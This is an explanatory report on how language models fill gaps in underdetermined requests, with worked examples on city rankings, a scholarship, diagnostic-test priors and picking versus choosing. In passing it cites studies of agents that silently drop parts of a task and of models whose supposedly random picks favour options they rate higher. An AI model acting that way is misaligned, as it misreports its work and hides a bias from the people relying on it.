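# Underdetermined Requests: How Language Models Supply Preferences and Priors the User Never Stated

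## What an underdetermined request is

An underdetermined request is a question or instruction that more than one answer would satisfy, given its premises, context and common knowledge. An example is "Which city is better to live in: Bengaluru, Mumbai or Delhi?" Anybody who replies "Bengaluru" has applied some rule for ranking cities that the question does not contain. People handle such requests all day, mostly without noticing. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, receive them too, and a model that names one city must get the missing rule from somewhere other than the user's words.

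Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, writes the ranking behind any such reply as a weighted sum:

V(c) = w₁·Job(c) + w₂·Cost(c) + w₃·Safety(c) + w₄·Climate(c) + w₅·Lifestyle(c)

Here c is a city, each term is the city's score on one factor, and each w is the importance of that factor. A job seeker may put most of the weight on jobs, a family on safety, and a student on cost. The set of weights is a selection criterion, which is the rule, weighting or value ordering that picks one of several admissible answers. The table below uses invented scores from 0 to 10, where a high score for cost means a cheap city, and leaves out lifestyle for brevity. Each "first" column gives one factor a weight of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each.

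| | Jobs | Cost | Safety | Climate | Jobs first | Cost first | Safety first | Climate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | 9 | 5 | 6 | 9 | **8.3** | 5.9 | 6.5 | **8.3** |
| Mumbai | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | **7.1** | 5.3 |
| Delhi | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6.2 | **6.2** | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Every city wins under some weighting, and the margins can be small. If the student lowers the weight on cost from 0.7 to 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly, Bengaluru overtakes Delhi by 6.2 to 5.9. Equal weights also favour Bengaluru, but they too are a choice. More accurate scores would not determine which city is best, since the weights would still be undecided. The score for jobs also depends on which career the student wants. Venugopal suggests Bengaluru for technology, Mumbai for finance or media, and Delhi for policy or government work.

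### Four kinds of gap

The city question lacks a criterion. Other requests lack a clear meaning, a fact or a prior probability. The difference matters because it affects who, if anyone, can supply what is missing.

A request may be missing part of its meaning. "Tell Annie I'm running late" is ambiguous if the speaker's phone has two contacts named Annie. The speaker knows which one she meant. A calendar entry may give a strong hint, but only she can confirm it.

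Some requests instead lack a fact about the case. The right dose of a medicine may depend on the patient's age, which the person asking may forget to mention. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a set of reasoning problems with one necessary piece removed, gives an even simpler example: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many are left? The answer is x − 1, where x is the number she started with, but x can't be worked out from the question. The user can often supply the missing fact, and when she can't, it can sometimes be found elsewhere. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians ask the patient, order a test or run a study, at very different costs and delays. It also notes that some gaps can't be filled with any available evidence. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which covers robots that answer questions about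 their surroundings, gives the example "Who put the vase on the table?" The robot can see the vase, but it can no longer observe who put it there.

A request with a missing criterion leaves open whom the answer should be better for and by what measure. The user can fill this gap if she has made up her mind, but she may not have. A person who has never moved house may have no settled view on how much rent a mild climate is worth. A listener then has no preference to discover, and the question has no single answer until someone decides. The decision may also belong to somebody else, as when a clerk asks which student should get a scholarship and the committee has never fixed its rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on vagueness traces part of the trouble to words such as "good", which leave open both which qualities count and how to combine them. Such words leave room for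 what the entry calls permissible disagreement. Two people could agree on every fact about the three cities and still rank them differently without either being mistaken.

The missing prior is the least visible of the four. A prior is the probability one gives a possibility before considering the evidence in the request. Suppose someone writes, "My test came back positive. Do I have the disease?", and the test detects 90% of people who are ill and wrongly flags 9% of those who are well. If one person in a hundred has the disease, about 9 ill and 89 healthy people in every 1,000 test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 9% chance of illness. If thirty in a hundred have it, the chance is about 81%. The user rarely knows how common the disease is. Health statistics may contain the figure, but somebody must still choose the right population, since people with symptoms differ from people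 in a routine screening. For a new disease there may be no count at all, and the prior is then a matter of judgement.

Ordinary questions often leave several things unspecified. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in a widely used test set of real search questions, and lists three things the question leaves open: which championship, what "richest" means, and at what date. A follow-up question about the championship alone would leave the other two unresolved.

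### "Ambiguous", "vague" and "underspecified"

Sources define these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves "ambiguous" for words and phrases with more than one meaning, such as "bat", and links "vague" to borderline cases, such as a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. A sentence like "I am going to visit one of my sisters" is neither ambiguous nor vague. Its meaning is plain, but it underspecifies which sister. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity in which the readings are close together. For example, "tall" could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the readings of "bat" are far apart.

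Research on language models draws its own distinction, between semantic ambiguity and underspecification. Li and colleagues describe a solver that first turns the words of a problem into variables, constraints and a target, and then works out the target. Semantic ambiguity arises in the first stage, when the words fit several problems, each of which has an answer. If the problem is clear but a value or constraint is missing, it is underspecified, and the difficulty arises in the second stage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues adopt this distinction for a practical reason. A careful reader can spot an ambiguity because the request contains the competing readings, but nothing in the text marks a missing fact, so a model can assign it a value and continue. *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks for AI agents, makes much the same distinction.

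Other groups use one word for all such requests, but they choose different words. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, call a query ambiguous if it has more than one valid solution. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle prefer "underspecified", and sort such questions into four types: a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an unclear word or reference (the football Giants or the baseball Giants), an open perspective (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily), and an open standard or preference (the "best" smartwatches). Readers comparing figures across papers have to check each paper's definition, because one paper's rate of "ambiguous" questions may include cases that another excludes.

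The two-way split is exact and useful for the egg and dosage examples, but it doesn't fit the city question well. The meaning of that question is clear, and complete information about the three cities would not answer it. From here on, this report therefore uses "underdetermined" for all four kinds of gap and states whether a meaning, fact, criterion or prior is missing. It uses "ambiguous" for a missing meaning and "vague" for words without a sharp boundary, except when discussing an author's own usage.

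### Why most gaps do no harm

People leave things unsaid because they expect the listener to work them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. He would be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant, but not at a butcher's. The listener fills the gap using the setting and what linguists call common ground, which is what both parties take for granted. Leaving things out is also efficient. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, recall the linguistic argument that ambiguity lets a smaller vocabulary express a wider range of meanings, though someone then has to do some work to resolve it. Many other gaps are harmless because the user does not care how the listener fills them. For example, few people who request a birthday poem would want to be asked how many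 lines it should have. Dutta and colleagues build this into their definitions by listing only the details that each simulated user cares about and accepting any reasonable assumption on every other point.

Some omissions do matter, and Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what users leave out in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent (a model that searches the literature and writes a report), selected the cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The first version lacked the scope of the question, such as a period or a population, in 45% of the 176, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer, including criteria for judging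 it, in 33%. The sample includes only questions that people rephrased, so it can't show how common such gaps are, and it comes from only three people, all in technical fields. Still, a third of these revisions added preferences about the answer, which the agent could not have found by searching the literature.

### How a language model comes to fill a gap

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers train the model on very large collections of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more likely. Regneri and colleagues trained small models from scratch on recipes or children's stories and scored them on next-token prediction. In some versions of the texts, they merged two unrelated words, such as "structure"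 and "marmelade", into one invented word. In others, they merged two related words, so that "mango" and "papaya" both became "papango". The trained models used context to distinguish the unrelated meanings, while "papango" stayed a general word for either fruit. At least at this small scale, a model can evidently continue a text without settling every detail in it.

A model trained only to predict text will continue documents rather than act as an assistant, so developers train it further on judgements of its answers. People or other models compare several replies to the same request and mark the best one, and training makes similar replies more likely. This is the main way a model learns to be helpful, and also the main way it acquires the judges' tastes.

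Both stages leave the model with tendencies that shape how it fills in what a request leaves out. What it fills in is its default. A default need not be bad. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model multiple-choice medical questions with only the opening information about each patient and did not let it ask anything. It chose the right option 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full case. The answer options narrow the guess, but the result suggests that a model can often guess correctly from learned associations when it lacks the facts. Those associations are less reliable when the missing information is the user's own taste. A waiter can see that the customer is sitting at a table, but a model has only text, perhaps including instructions from the developer and notes from earlier conversations, and must infer the rest of the common ground from what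 people generally write or prefer.

### The possible responses

Faced with the city question, a model has five basic options.

| Response | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Answer silently | "Bengaluru." |
| Answer with a stated assumption | "I'm assuming you work in technology. If so, Bengaluru." |
| Answer conditionally | "Bengaluru for a career in technology, Mumbai for finance or media, Delhi for government work." |
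| Ask | "What matters most to you in a city?" |
| Decline | "I can't say which of them is better." |

In a silent answer, the criterion used to pick Bengaluru is a hidden criterion, meaning that it shaped the reply but the user never learns of it. A stated assumption shows the user how the gap was filled so that she can correct it. A conditional answer gives one result for each plausible criterion, and a clarifying question asks the user to fill the gap before the model answers or acts. Venugopal's larger claim is that there is a formal trilemma between correctness, neutrality and usefulness, and he groups asking with declining because neither names a city. The two differ for the user, because a question gives her a chance to supply what is missing.

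Real replies blur these categories. "Bengaluru, because of its job market" states a criterion but doesn't indicate that a different one would have favoured another city. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how AI agents behave on everyday tasks. It separates agents that ask and wait from agents that ask while continuing to work, and adds a category for those that silently drop the affected part of the task. To classify a mixed reply, its raters find the first missing fact that could change the result and judge only the agent's first response to it. A question that pauses the work takes precedence over one asked while the work continues, and both take precedence over a flagged assumption.

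## Why a decisive answer needs a criterion or a prior

A model that answers "Bengaluru" has added a ranking that the question did not contain. Venugopal argues in a May 2026 preprint that when a request leaves the answer open, no reply can be correct, neutral and decisive at once. Several steps of his argument fail as stated, but a weaker claim holds, and it applies to missing probabilities as well as missing preferences.

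### The conjecture and its proof

Venugopal borrows the form of his argument from the CAP theorem, a result about databases that keep copies of their records on several machines. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, where a partition is a network failure that cuts some machines off from others. Suppose a bank has copies in Mumbai and Delhi, the link between them fails, and a customer in Delhi asks for her balance. The Delhi machine can withhold the figure until the link is back, which makes the system unavailable, or report the last figure it has, which may be out of date and therefore inconsistent with the Mumbai copy. Eric Brewer conjectured the theorem in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later.

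In the version for language models, an underdetermined prompt takes the place of the broken link. Let F be the facts and premises in the prompt, and let S be the set of answers compatible with F. If S has exactly one member, the prompt has one answer. If S has two or more, the prompt is underdetermined. Venugopal defines three properties that a reply might have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
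| Strong correctness | F entails the reply. A plausible reply that does not follow from F fails. |
| Strict non-bias | The model does not present one member of S as uniquely preferable, unless F justifies the preference or the model states an additional assumption. |
| Decisive utility | The reply gives a concrete answer, instead of only refusing or asking a question. |

"Bias" here means any preference, prior or ranking rule that the premises do not support, not only prejudice against a social group. A model that always recommends the cheaper of two hotels would be biased in this sense, even if most travellers thought the rule sensible.

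The conjecture is that when S has more than one member, no reply can be decisive, unbiased and strongly correct at once. For the proof, Venugopal takes a prompt with two possible answers, where F entails neither and gives no reason to rank one above the other. A decisive reply must name one of the two, but he argues that an unbiased reply cannot, because F does not rank them. A reply that names either answer also cannot be strongly correct, since F does not entail that answer. The model can restore correctness only by adding a criterion, θ, such that F and θ together entail one answer. If the user did not supply θ and nothing else justifies it, θ is a bias.

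He also writes the model's answer as the result of an optimisation:

answer = the member a of S for which V_θ(a) is largest

V is a value function that scores every possible answer, and θ is its settings, such as the five weights in the city question. The answer can be correct by the user's criterion if she supplied θ, but if θ stays hidden, the answer is biased, though it may be useful.

### The scholarship and the choice of scale

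Venugopal's main example concerns two students. Student A has a grade point average (GPA) of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has a GPA of 8.7 and severe need. Who should receive the scholarship? A wins if only merit counts, and B wins if only need counts. A mixed rule gives each student the score

V = α × grade + (1 − α) × need

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on merit, and both measures are on a common scale. He observes that a high α favours A and a low α favours B. He does not say how high α must be, and the answer depends on the scale.

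One obvious method is to divide the GPA by 10 and to score moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1. The scores are then:

V(A) = 0.95α + 0.5(1 − α)

V(B) = 0.87α + 1(1 − α)

A leads by 0.08 on grades and B leads by 0.5 on need. A wins only if 0.08α > 0.5(1 − α), so α, the weight on grades, must exceed about 0.86. Another common method rescales each measure so that the lowest candidate scores 0 and the highest scores 1. A then scores 1 for grades and 0 for need, B scores the reverse, and A wins if α exceeds 0.5. A committee that gives grades 60% of the weight would therefore choose B by the first method and A by the second.

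Stretching the scales also lets a candidate who can't win change the result. Suppose a third student, C, applies with a GPA of 6.0 and no financial need. C scores 0 on both measures, so C loses under any weighting. But the grades now run from 6.0 to 9.5, so B's 8.7 counts as 0.77 instead of 0, and A's moderate need counts as 0.5. The tipping point moves to 0.69, and the committee that gives merit 60% switches from A to B because C applied.

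| Scale | A's grade and need | B's grade and need | A wins if α exceeds | Value of one step of need when α = 0.6 | Winner when α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPA divided by 10 | 0.95 and 0.5 | 0.87 and 1 | 0.86 | 3.3 grade points | B |
| Stretched between A and B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 grade points | A |
| Stretched with C included | 1 and 0.5 | 0.77 and 1 | 0.69 | 1.2 grade points | B |

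The fifth column explains the changes. A is 0.8 grade points ahead, and B is one step ahead in need, from moderate to severe. Under any weighted sum, B wins if that step is worth more than 0.8 grade points, and A wins if it is worth less. The same 60% weight on merit can mean very different exchange rates, depending on the scale. If a model reported only "I weighted merit at 60% and need at 40%", a committee could not check the result without knowing the scale. If it reported "I treated severe need as worth about three grade points more than moderate need", the committee would know what it had to agree or disagree with.

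Adding up weighted scores is a further choice. A committee might instead require a GPA of at least 8.5 and then give the money to the neediest student who qualifies. B would win under that rule, which uses no weights or exchange rate.

### Three properties or two?

Venugopal's proof presents a dilemma, in which a model can either be decisive or be both correct and unbiased. In a trilemma, giving up any one of the three properties would allow the other two. The premises entail neither "A" nor "B", so a model that names either student fails the test of strong correctness, however much bias it is allowed. Correctness and decisiveness therefore conflict even without the requirement of non-bias. Venugopal says that a correct and decisive answer must be biased, but by his own definitions no such answer exists. Giving up correctness doesn't help either, because in the proof an unbiased reply may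 not name a student at all.

A dilemma is also closer to the CAP theorem, in which a network failure is the condition that forces a choice between consistency and availability. The matching claim about language models would be that an underdetermined prompt forces a choice between stating only what the prompt entails and giving a concrete answer.

Non-bias matters if one replaces strong correctness with what Venugopal calls conditional correctness, which requires only that F and θ together entail the answer. In the scholarship example, "A, because A has the higher GPA" is conditionally correct and decisive, but it leaves open where the merit rule came from. Conditional correctness is also very easy to achieve, since "B, because the scholarship should go to the later letter of the alphabet" qualifies too. Someone must still decide which criteria are reasonable, and the formalism does not help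 with that.

The proof also uses a stricter notion of non-bias than the definition does. Under the definition, a model may say "Assuming the scholarship rewards merit, A", because it has stated its assumption. In the proof, Venugopal requires an unbiased reply to name neither student, even if it states an assumption. Under the definition, then, a reply can be both decisive and unbiased. He relies on this at the end of the paper, in a policy that includes recommendations with stated assumptions.

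Such replies can meet even the strict standard of correctness if the model phrases them as conditionals. In ordinary logic, F and θ together entail an answer exactly when F alone entails "if θ, then that answer". For example, "If only grades count, A should get it" follows from the facts about the two students. This reply is decisive for a clerk who knows that the fund rewards grades. If her committee has never fixed a rule, she still does not know whom to pay, but she now knows what to ask the committee.

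A smaller problem is that Venugopal scores refusals and questions as strongly correct, even though a question is neither true nor false, so no set of premises can entail it. The natural fix is to call a reply correct if it asserts nothing beyond the premises, which would make both refusals and silence correct.

### Which answers belong in the set?

"Name a prime number below 10" has four admissible answers (2, 3, 5 and 7), so it is underdetermined by Venugopal's definition. Yet a model that answers "3" is correct and concrete, and it does not present 3 as better than 7. All three properties hold, so the conjecture is false as a formula about every prompt with more than one admissible answer. Venugopal's wording is more careful, since he writes that a model "cannot always" satisfy all three. His proof avoids such cases by assuming that F entails neither answer. The difficulty arises when the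 user wants the best or right answer and the premises do not determine which answer that is.

In the city question, Venugopal lists "depends on criteria" as a possible answer alongside the three cities. By the test in his proof, "It depends" would then be a decisive reply, although elsewhere he scores a reply of the same kind zero for decisiveness. Allowing only the type of answer the user asked for, here cities, would solve this. That rule is harder to apply to his third example, whether a company should prioritise profit or employee well-being, because he lists "balanced approach" as a possible answer, and that may be a considered position or a way of avoiding the question.

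Venugopal warns against false balance. The answer "both options are equally good" is a claim that the premises may not support, because the lack of a reason to rank A above B is not evidence that they are equal.

### A disclosed coin flip

A decisive answer can be neutral if the user accepts a lottery. A model could reply, "Nothing you have told me settles this, so I flipped a coin, and it came up A." The proof counts this reply as biased because it names a student. But the reply is neutral by the definition and in the ordinary sense of the word, since neither student had an advantage and the model does not claim that A deserves the money more. It lacks strong correctness because the facts do not entail that A should win.

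But a lottery is also a rule for awarding scholarships, and it disregards both grades and need, which the committee presumably recorded for a reason. The odds also depend on how the options are listed. Mumbai has one chance in three in a draw among Bengaluru, Mumbai and Delhi, but one in two in a draw between "on the coast" and "inland", because it is the only coastal city of the three. The draw must also be random. In *Value Leakage* (2026), several models that were supposed to pick an activity at random favoured activities they rated higher, so a model should call an external random number generator when the draw needs to be fair.

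### What counts as a premise

Venugopal defines F as the facts and premises explicitly available in the prompt. But his example of a prompt with a single answer is "What is the capital of France?", and he notes that the answer "Paris" needs factual knowledge from outside the prompt. If F held only the user's words, nothing in it would rule out Lyon, and nearly every question would be underdetermined. If F also includes general knowledge, the question about France has one answer, but the question about the three cities still has several.

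General knowledge is not enough for a decisive answer either. Suppose a user asks, "Should I put out the fire in my kitchen or finish my tea first?" Neither her question nor the physics of fire establishes that she wants to keep her house. Strictly speaking, a model that tells her to put out the fire has imposed a preference. Nobody would want the model to stay neutral here, so the premises it may use have to include ordinary human aims, unless the user indicates otherwise.

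The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose the clerk with the two students had written earlier that she works for a hardship fund. That suggests need should decide, but some hardship funds also require good grades. If she had uploaded the fund's rules, and they awarded the money to the neediest applicant with a GPA above 8, the answer would be B, and the model would not need to supply a preference of its own. A new premise can remove answers from S but cannot add any. The number of underdetermined requests therefore depends on how much context one counts, and two people may disagree about whether a model was biased because they disagree about what the context settled.

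Context often makes one criterion likely but not certain. Suppose that 80 of every 100 clerks who send this question work for funds that put need first. A model that names B would suit those 80 and mislead the other 20. The model could name B without itself preferring need to merit, by filling in the missing criterion with a guess about the user's. That guess is a prior, and the user still would not see it unless the model mentioned it.

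### What survives

A committee that puts merit first and a committee that puts need first can agree on every fact about the two students and still choose differently, so the facts cannot explain the difference between their answers. If a model has only those facts and names a student, something else selected the answer: a criterion, a guess about the user's criterion, or an arbitrary procedure such as a coin flip. This argument survives the objections and does not depend on the analogy with databases or on a strict standard of entailment. It implies that a model with more knowledge and better reasoning would still need something besides the facts to choose, and that a test which compares the model's answer with an answer key will measure agreement with whoever wrote the key.

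The argument does not show that a model contains a value function. One can invent a function that scores any given answer highest, so the formula fits careless and thoughtful replies alike. A model would answer "A" if it gave merit a weight of 0.9 on the first scale, but also if it favoured whichever student the prompt names first. An experimenter can separate these explanations by swapping the order of the students, varying their grades, and checking whether one rule fits all the answers. A model that samples its text may also answer "A" in seven runs out of ten and "B" in the rest. A value function with a single highest score would give the same answer every time, so describing such a model requires probabilities for the answers as well as scores.

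Inconsistent choices are also hard to interpret. In the usual formal sense, a person's choices are rational if they fit a consistent ordering, so whoever prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. According to an abstract in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, a 1977 special issue of *Social Research*, someone who takes A over B, then B over C, then C over A is not necessarily irrational. Her tastes may have changed between the choices, for example. A change in the prompt's wording could have the same effect in a model.

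### Can a prior be neutral?

Entailment is too strict a standard for most questions about the world. No timetable or weather report entails that the 8:15 train will be late. A model can at best give a probability, which requires a starting point, called a prior, as well as evidence.

The traditional way to set a prior without evidence is to give every possibility the same probability if there is no known reason to expect one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference, though he was critical of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. The rule works well for a prize behind one of three doors, where each door gets a probability of one third. A model that followed it when it had no information about a case might seem neutral.

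The probability that the principle of indifference gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a user asks whether her late parcel is lost. The principle gives a probability of one half if the alternatives are "lost" and "not lost", but one third if they are "lost", "delayed" and "left with a neighbour". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the probability theorist Terrence Fine, who argues that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about its combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle assigns them different probabilities.

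With continuous quantities, there may be no natural way to divide up the possibilities. The encyclopedia adapts an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has a face of at most 1/4 square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if every face area between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and 1/8 if every volume is. If the k-th power of the side is uniform, the probability is (1/2)ᵏ, which can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on k. If a user asks whether the next cube will fit in a half-foot box, one model could answer "even odds" and another "probably not," even though both answers are presented as free of assumptions.

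Physics has cases of this kind. Take two particles, each of which can be in either of two states, and ask how likely they are to share a state. If we keep track of which particle is which, there are four arrangements and the answer is 1/2 (Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics). If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements and the answer is 2/3 (Bose–Einstein statistics). If no two particles may share a state, the answer is 0 (Fermi–Dirac statistics). Photons follow Bose–Einstein statistics, some other particles follow Fermi–Dirac, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no known particles follow Maxwell–Boltzmann. Physicists could not have worked out which statistics each particle follows from symmetry alone.

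### Entropy and symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed two ways to improve on the principle. One is to choose, from all the probability assignments that fit what one knows, the assignment with the greatest entropy. Entropy is a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With a finite list of possibilities and no other information, the rule gives each an equal share, as the principle of indifference does. Its advantage is that it can also use partial knowledge. If couriers lose 2% of late parcels, and the user knows nothing more, the rule gives "lost" a probability of 0.02 and divides the rest equally, with 0.49 each for "delayed" and "left with a neighbour". But the result still depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the user splits "delayed" into "held at customs" and "held at the depot", each of the three remaining possibilities gets about 0.33,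 and the total probability of a delay rises from 0.49 to 0.65. When the list is infinite, no equal assignment exists, and the rule needs a further constraint from background knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no general theory of which constraint to use when.

Jaynes also proposed an invariance condition, under which two problems that involve the same knowledge should receive the same probabilities. The length, area and volume versions of the cube question describe one factory, so they should have one answer. If the cubes have a minimum size, we can meet this condition by treating every doubling as equally likely, so that a side between 0.1 and 0.2 feet has the same probability as a side between 0.2 and 0.4. With a smallest side of 0.1 feet, the chance that a cube fits the half-foot box is about 70%. With a smallest side of 0.01 feet, it is about 85%.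 The original question allows sides all the way down to 0, and as the minimum approaches 0 the probability approaches 1. The condition removes the arbitrary choice between length, area and volume, but someone still has to find out how small the cubes can be.

Defenders of equal probabilities say that the rule adds no information, whereas any unequal assignment would claim some knowledge. Critics reply that a person in complete ignorance should use a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0 to 1, or none at all. A range reflects how little the person knows, but it may be too wide for the user to act on, much like a refusal to name a city. Equal probabilities are easy to defend when the alternatives are as clear as three closed doors, but few requests to a language model have such clearly defined alternatives.

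### The same test result with different base rates

The patient with a positive test, whose chance of illness depended on how common the disease is, shows how much a prior can matter. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* uses the same detection and error rates, 90% and 9%, for a mammogram. Bayes' rule combines them with the prevalence, the share of women like her who have the disease:

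P(ill, given a positive test) = (prevalence × 0.90) / (prevalence × 0.90 + (1 − prevalence) × 0.09)

With a prevalence of 1%, this gives the familiar 9%. With 10%, it gives 0.09 / 0.171, or about 53%.

A positive result is ten times as likely in an ill woman as in a healthy one (90% versus 9%), so it multiplies the odds of illness by ten, whatever those odds were before the test.

| Prevalence | Odds of illness before the test | Odds after a positive test | Chance of illness |
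|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The test result multiplies the prior odds of illness by ten, so the patient is more likely ill than well if the prevalence in her group is above 1 in 11 (about 9.1%), and more likely well if it is below. This threshold has the same role as the tipping weight in the scholarship example. The answer "You probably have it" assumes a prevalence above the threshold, even if the model never mentions prevalence.

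A model would get the 91% in the bottom row if it applied the principle of indifference and treated "ill" and "well" as equally likely before the test. For a disease that affects one woman in a hundred, 91% is about ten times too high. The mistake is easy to miss because readers can confuse 91% with the test's 90% detection rate. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* reports that, in repeated studies, even most physicians did not know how to calculate the chance of illness after a positive result.

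If the patient asks what to do, the model also needs a criterion. Suppose the benefit of treating an ill patient is four times the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile, on average, if her chance of illness is above 20%. With a prevalence of 1% she should not start treatment on this result alone, and with 10% she should. If the benefit were twenty times the harm, the threshold would fall to about 5%, and she should start at either prevalence. Two doctors who disagree about treatment may therefore disagree about how common the disease is, how bad the side effects are, or both.

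The doctors can settle a disagreement about prevalence by counting cases, once they agree on which group of patients to count. If they disagree about how much nausea a given reduction in risk is worth, they have to ask the patient, because counting cases won't settle it.

Evidence in the request itself reduces the influence of the prior, but how quickly it does so is also open. Suppose a shopkeeper reports that three of a new supplier's first four deliveries were late, and asks how likely the next one is to be late. The possible outcomes are early, on time and late. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised a family of rules for such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

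P(next is late) = (number late so far + λ/k) / (number of deliveries so far + λ)

Here k is the number of possible outcomes, and λ sets how heavily the rule weights equal probabilities against the observed cases. The shopkeeper's figure is 67% with λ = 1, 57% with λ = 3, and 38% with λ = 30, which is close to the one third that the rule gives before any deliveries. Carnap hoped to derive such probabilities from logic, but critics objected that any value of λ is arbitrary. The choice among these values would hardly matter after a thousand deliveries, but people tend to ask for advice when they have seen only a few cases.

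### Picking and choosing

Some requests have many acceptable answers and need no criterion for deciding among them. A parent who asks for a name for the cat in a bedtime story may be equally happy with Milo or Oscar. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described such cases in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". In their terms, a person chooses when her preferences determine which option she takes, and picks when she is indifferent between the options but takes one anyway. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Picking vs. Choosing* that picking is often easier than choosing.

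In her later essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit describes a guest offered a bowl of candies that look identical to him. He may take only one and would rather have one than none, so he has a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one. He takes one anyway, although Leibniz, whom she quotes, held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things because a choice must have some reason. Stone (2011) explains in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons do not single out an option, a person falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. He distinguishes this from a coin toss, which is a formal lottery. He also argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The guest could justify his pick by pointing out that nothing favoured any other candy, but not by claiming that his was the best.

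This qualifies Venugopal's claim that selection requires a preference. His formula would give Milo and Oscar the same highest score and return both. The model has to break the tie, but it can do so without relying on a value or a belief about the user, and picking "Milo" does not steer the parent away from anything she wanted.

A model can't conclude from its own lack of information that the user is indifferent, though. If a traveller asks it to book one of two hotels with the same price and rating, the model may have no information that separates them, but she might care a great deal because one is next door to her sister. The size of the stakes is also a poor guide to whether the user is indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit stresses that the decisions she calls small need not be trivial, because the balance of reasons defines them. A patient who needs one of two equally effective drugs with the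 same side effects has much at stake, but can still simply pick.

The scholarship, by contrast, is what *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* calls a hard case: there are reasons for each option, weighing them does not settle the choice, and yet picking arbitrarily seems wrong. A small advantage breaks a tie but may not settle a hard case. If the host tapes a coin to one of the candies, the guest will take that one. But if student A's GPA rises from 9.5 to 9.6, a committee that was torn between merit and need will probably still be torn, because the students were never exactly level and the committee had not worked out how to compare them.

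A value function cannot represent that situation, because once its weights are set, it either ranks any two options or scores them as equal. Another abstract in the 1977 issue of Social Research, which Morgenbesser edited, traces the problem to standard decision theory, where theorists start from preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked and then add indifference to complete the ordering. A model that follows the same procedure would report a tie or toss a coin when the user still needs to think about how the options compare.

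For the largest personal decisions, even a user who can state all her weights may not have supplied enough to determine an answer. Ullmann-Margalit reserves the word "opting" for decisions that a person knows she cannot reverse and that are likely to change her beliefs and values. One of her examples is a talented young person choosing between careers as a concert pianist and a mathematician. Suppose such a person asks a model for advice and explains exactly how much she values performing, solitude, income and fame. Ten years in either career might teach her to value what it offers, so each could come out ahead by the values it would give her. If the model ranks the careers by her present weights, it gives her present values priority over her later ones, which she may not have intended.

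## How filling a gap becomes a value judgement

A language model makes a value judgement when it picks a scholarship winner, but not when it picks a name for the cat in a bedtime story. Philosophers of science have long argued about which choices involve value judgements, because scientists also make choices that their evidence leaves open. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, groups several of their arguments as "inevitability arguments". Each concludes that moral, political or practical values must settle a particular scientific choice that the evidence does not.

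Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists need value judgements to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, because the right amount depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A librarian who mainly fears a penalty for breaking a rule on sexual content will remove a novel on slight suspicion, while one who mainly fears depriving students of a good book will want stronger evidence. Helen Longino argued in 1990 that scientists who start from different background assumptions can disagree about what an observation is evidence for, and that they need values to choose between those assumptions.

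Ward points out that philosophers in this debate often misunderstand one another because "value-laden" has at least four meanings. A choice can be value-laden because values justify it, motivate the person who makes it, or causally influence it, or because it affects something people value. Her example of causal influence is a thrifty mother, Keira, who lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter and lets her son Randall pick the cutest. Keira's thrift influenced the choice, though Randall never thought about money. Similarly, the values of the people who judge a model's replies during training can influence which student the model names. Whether or not the model has anything like motives, its choice affects both students.

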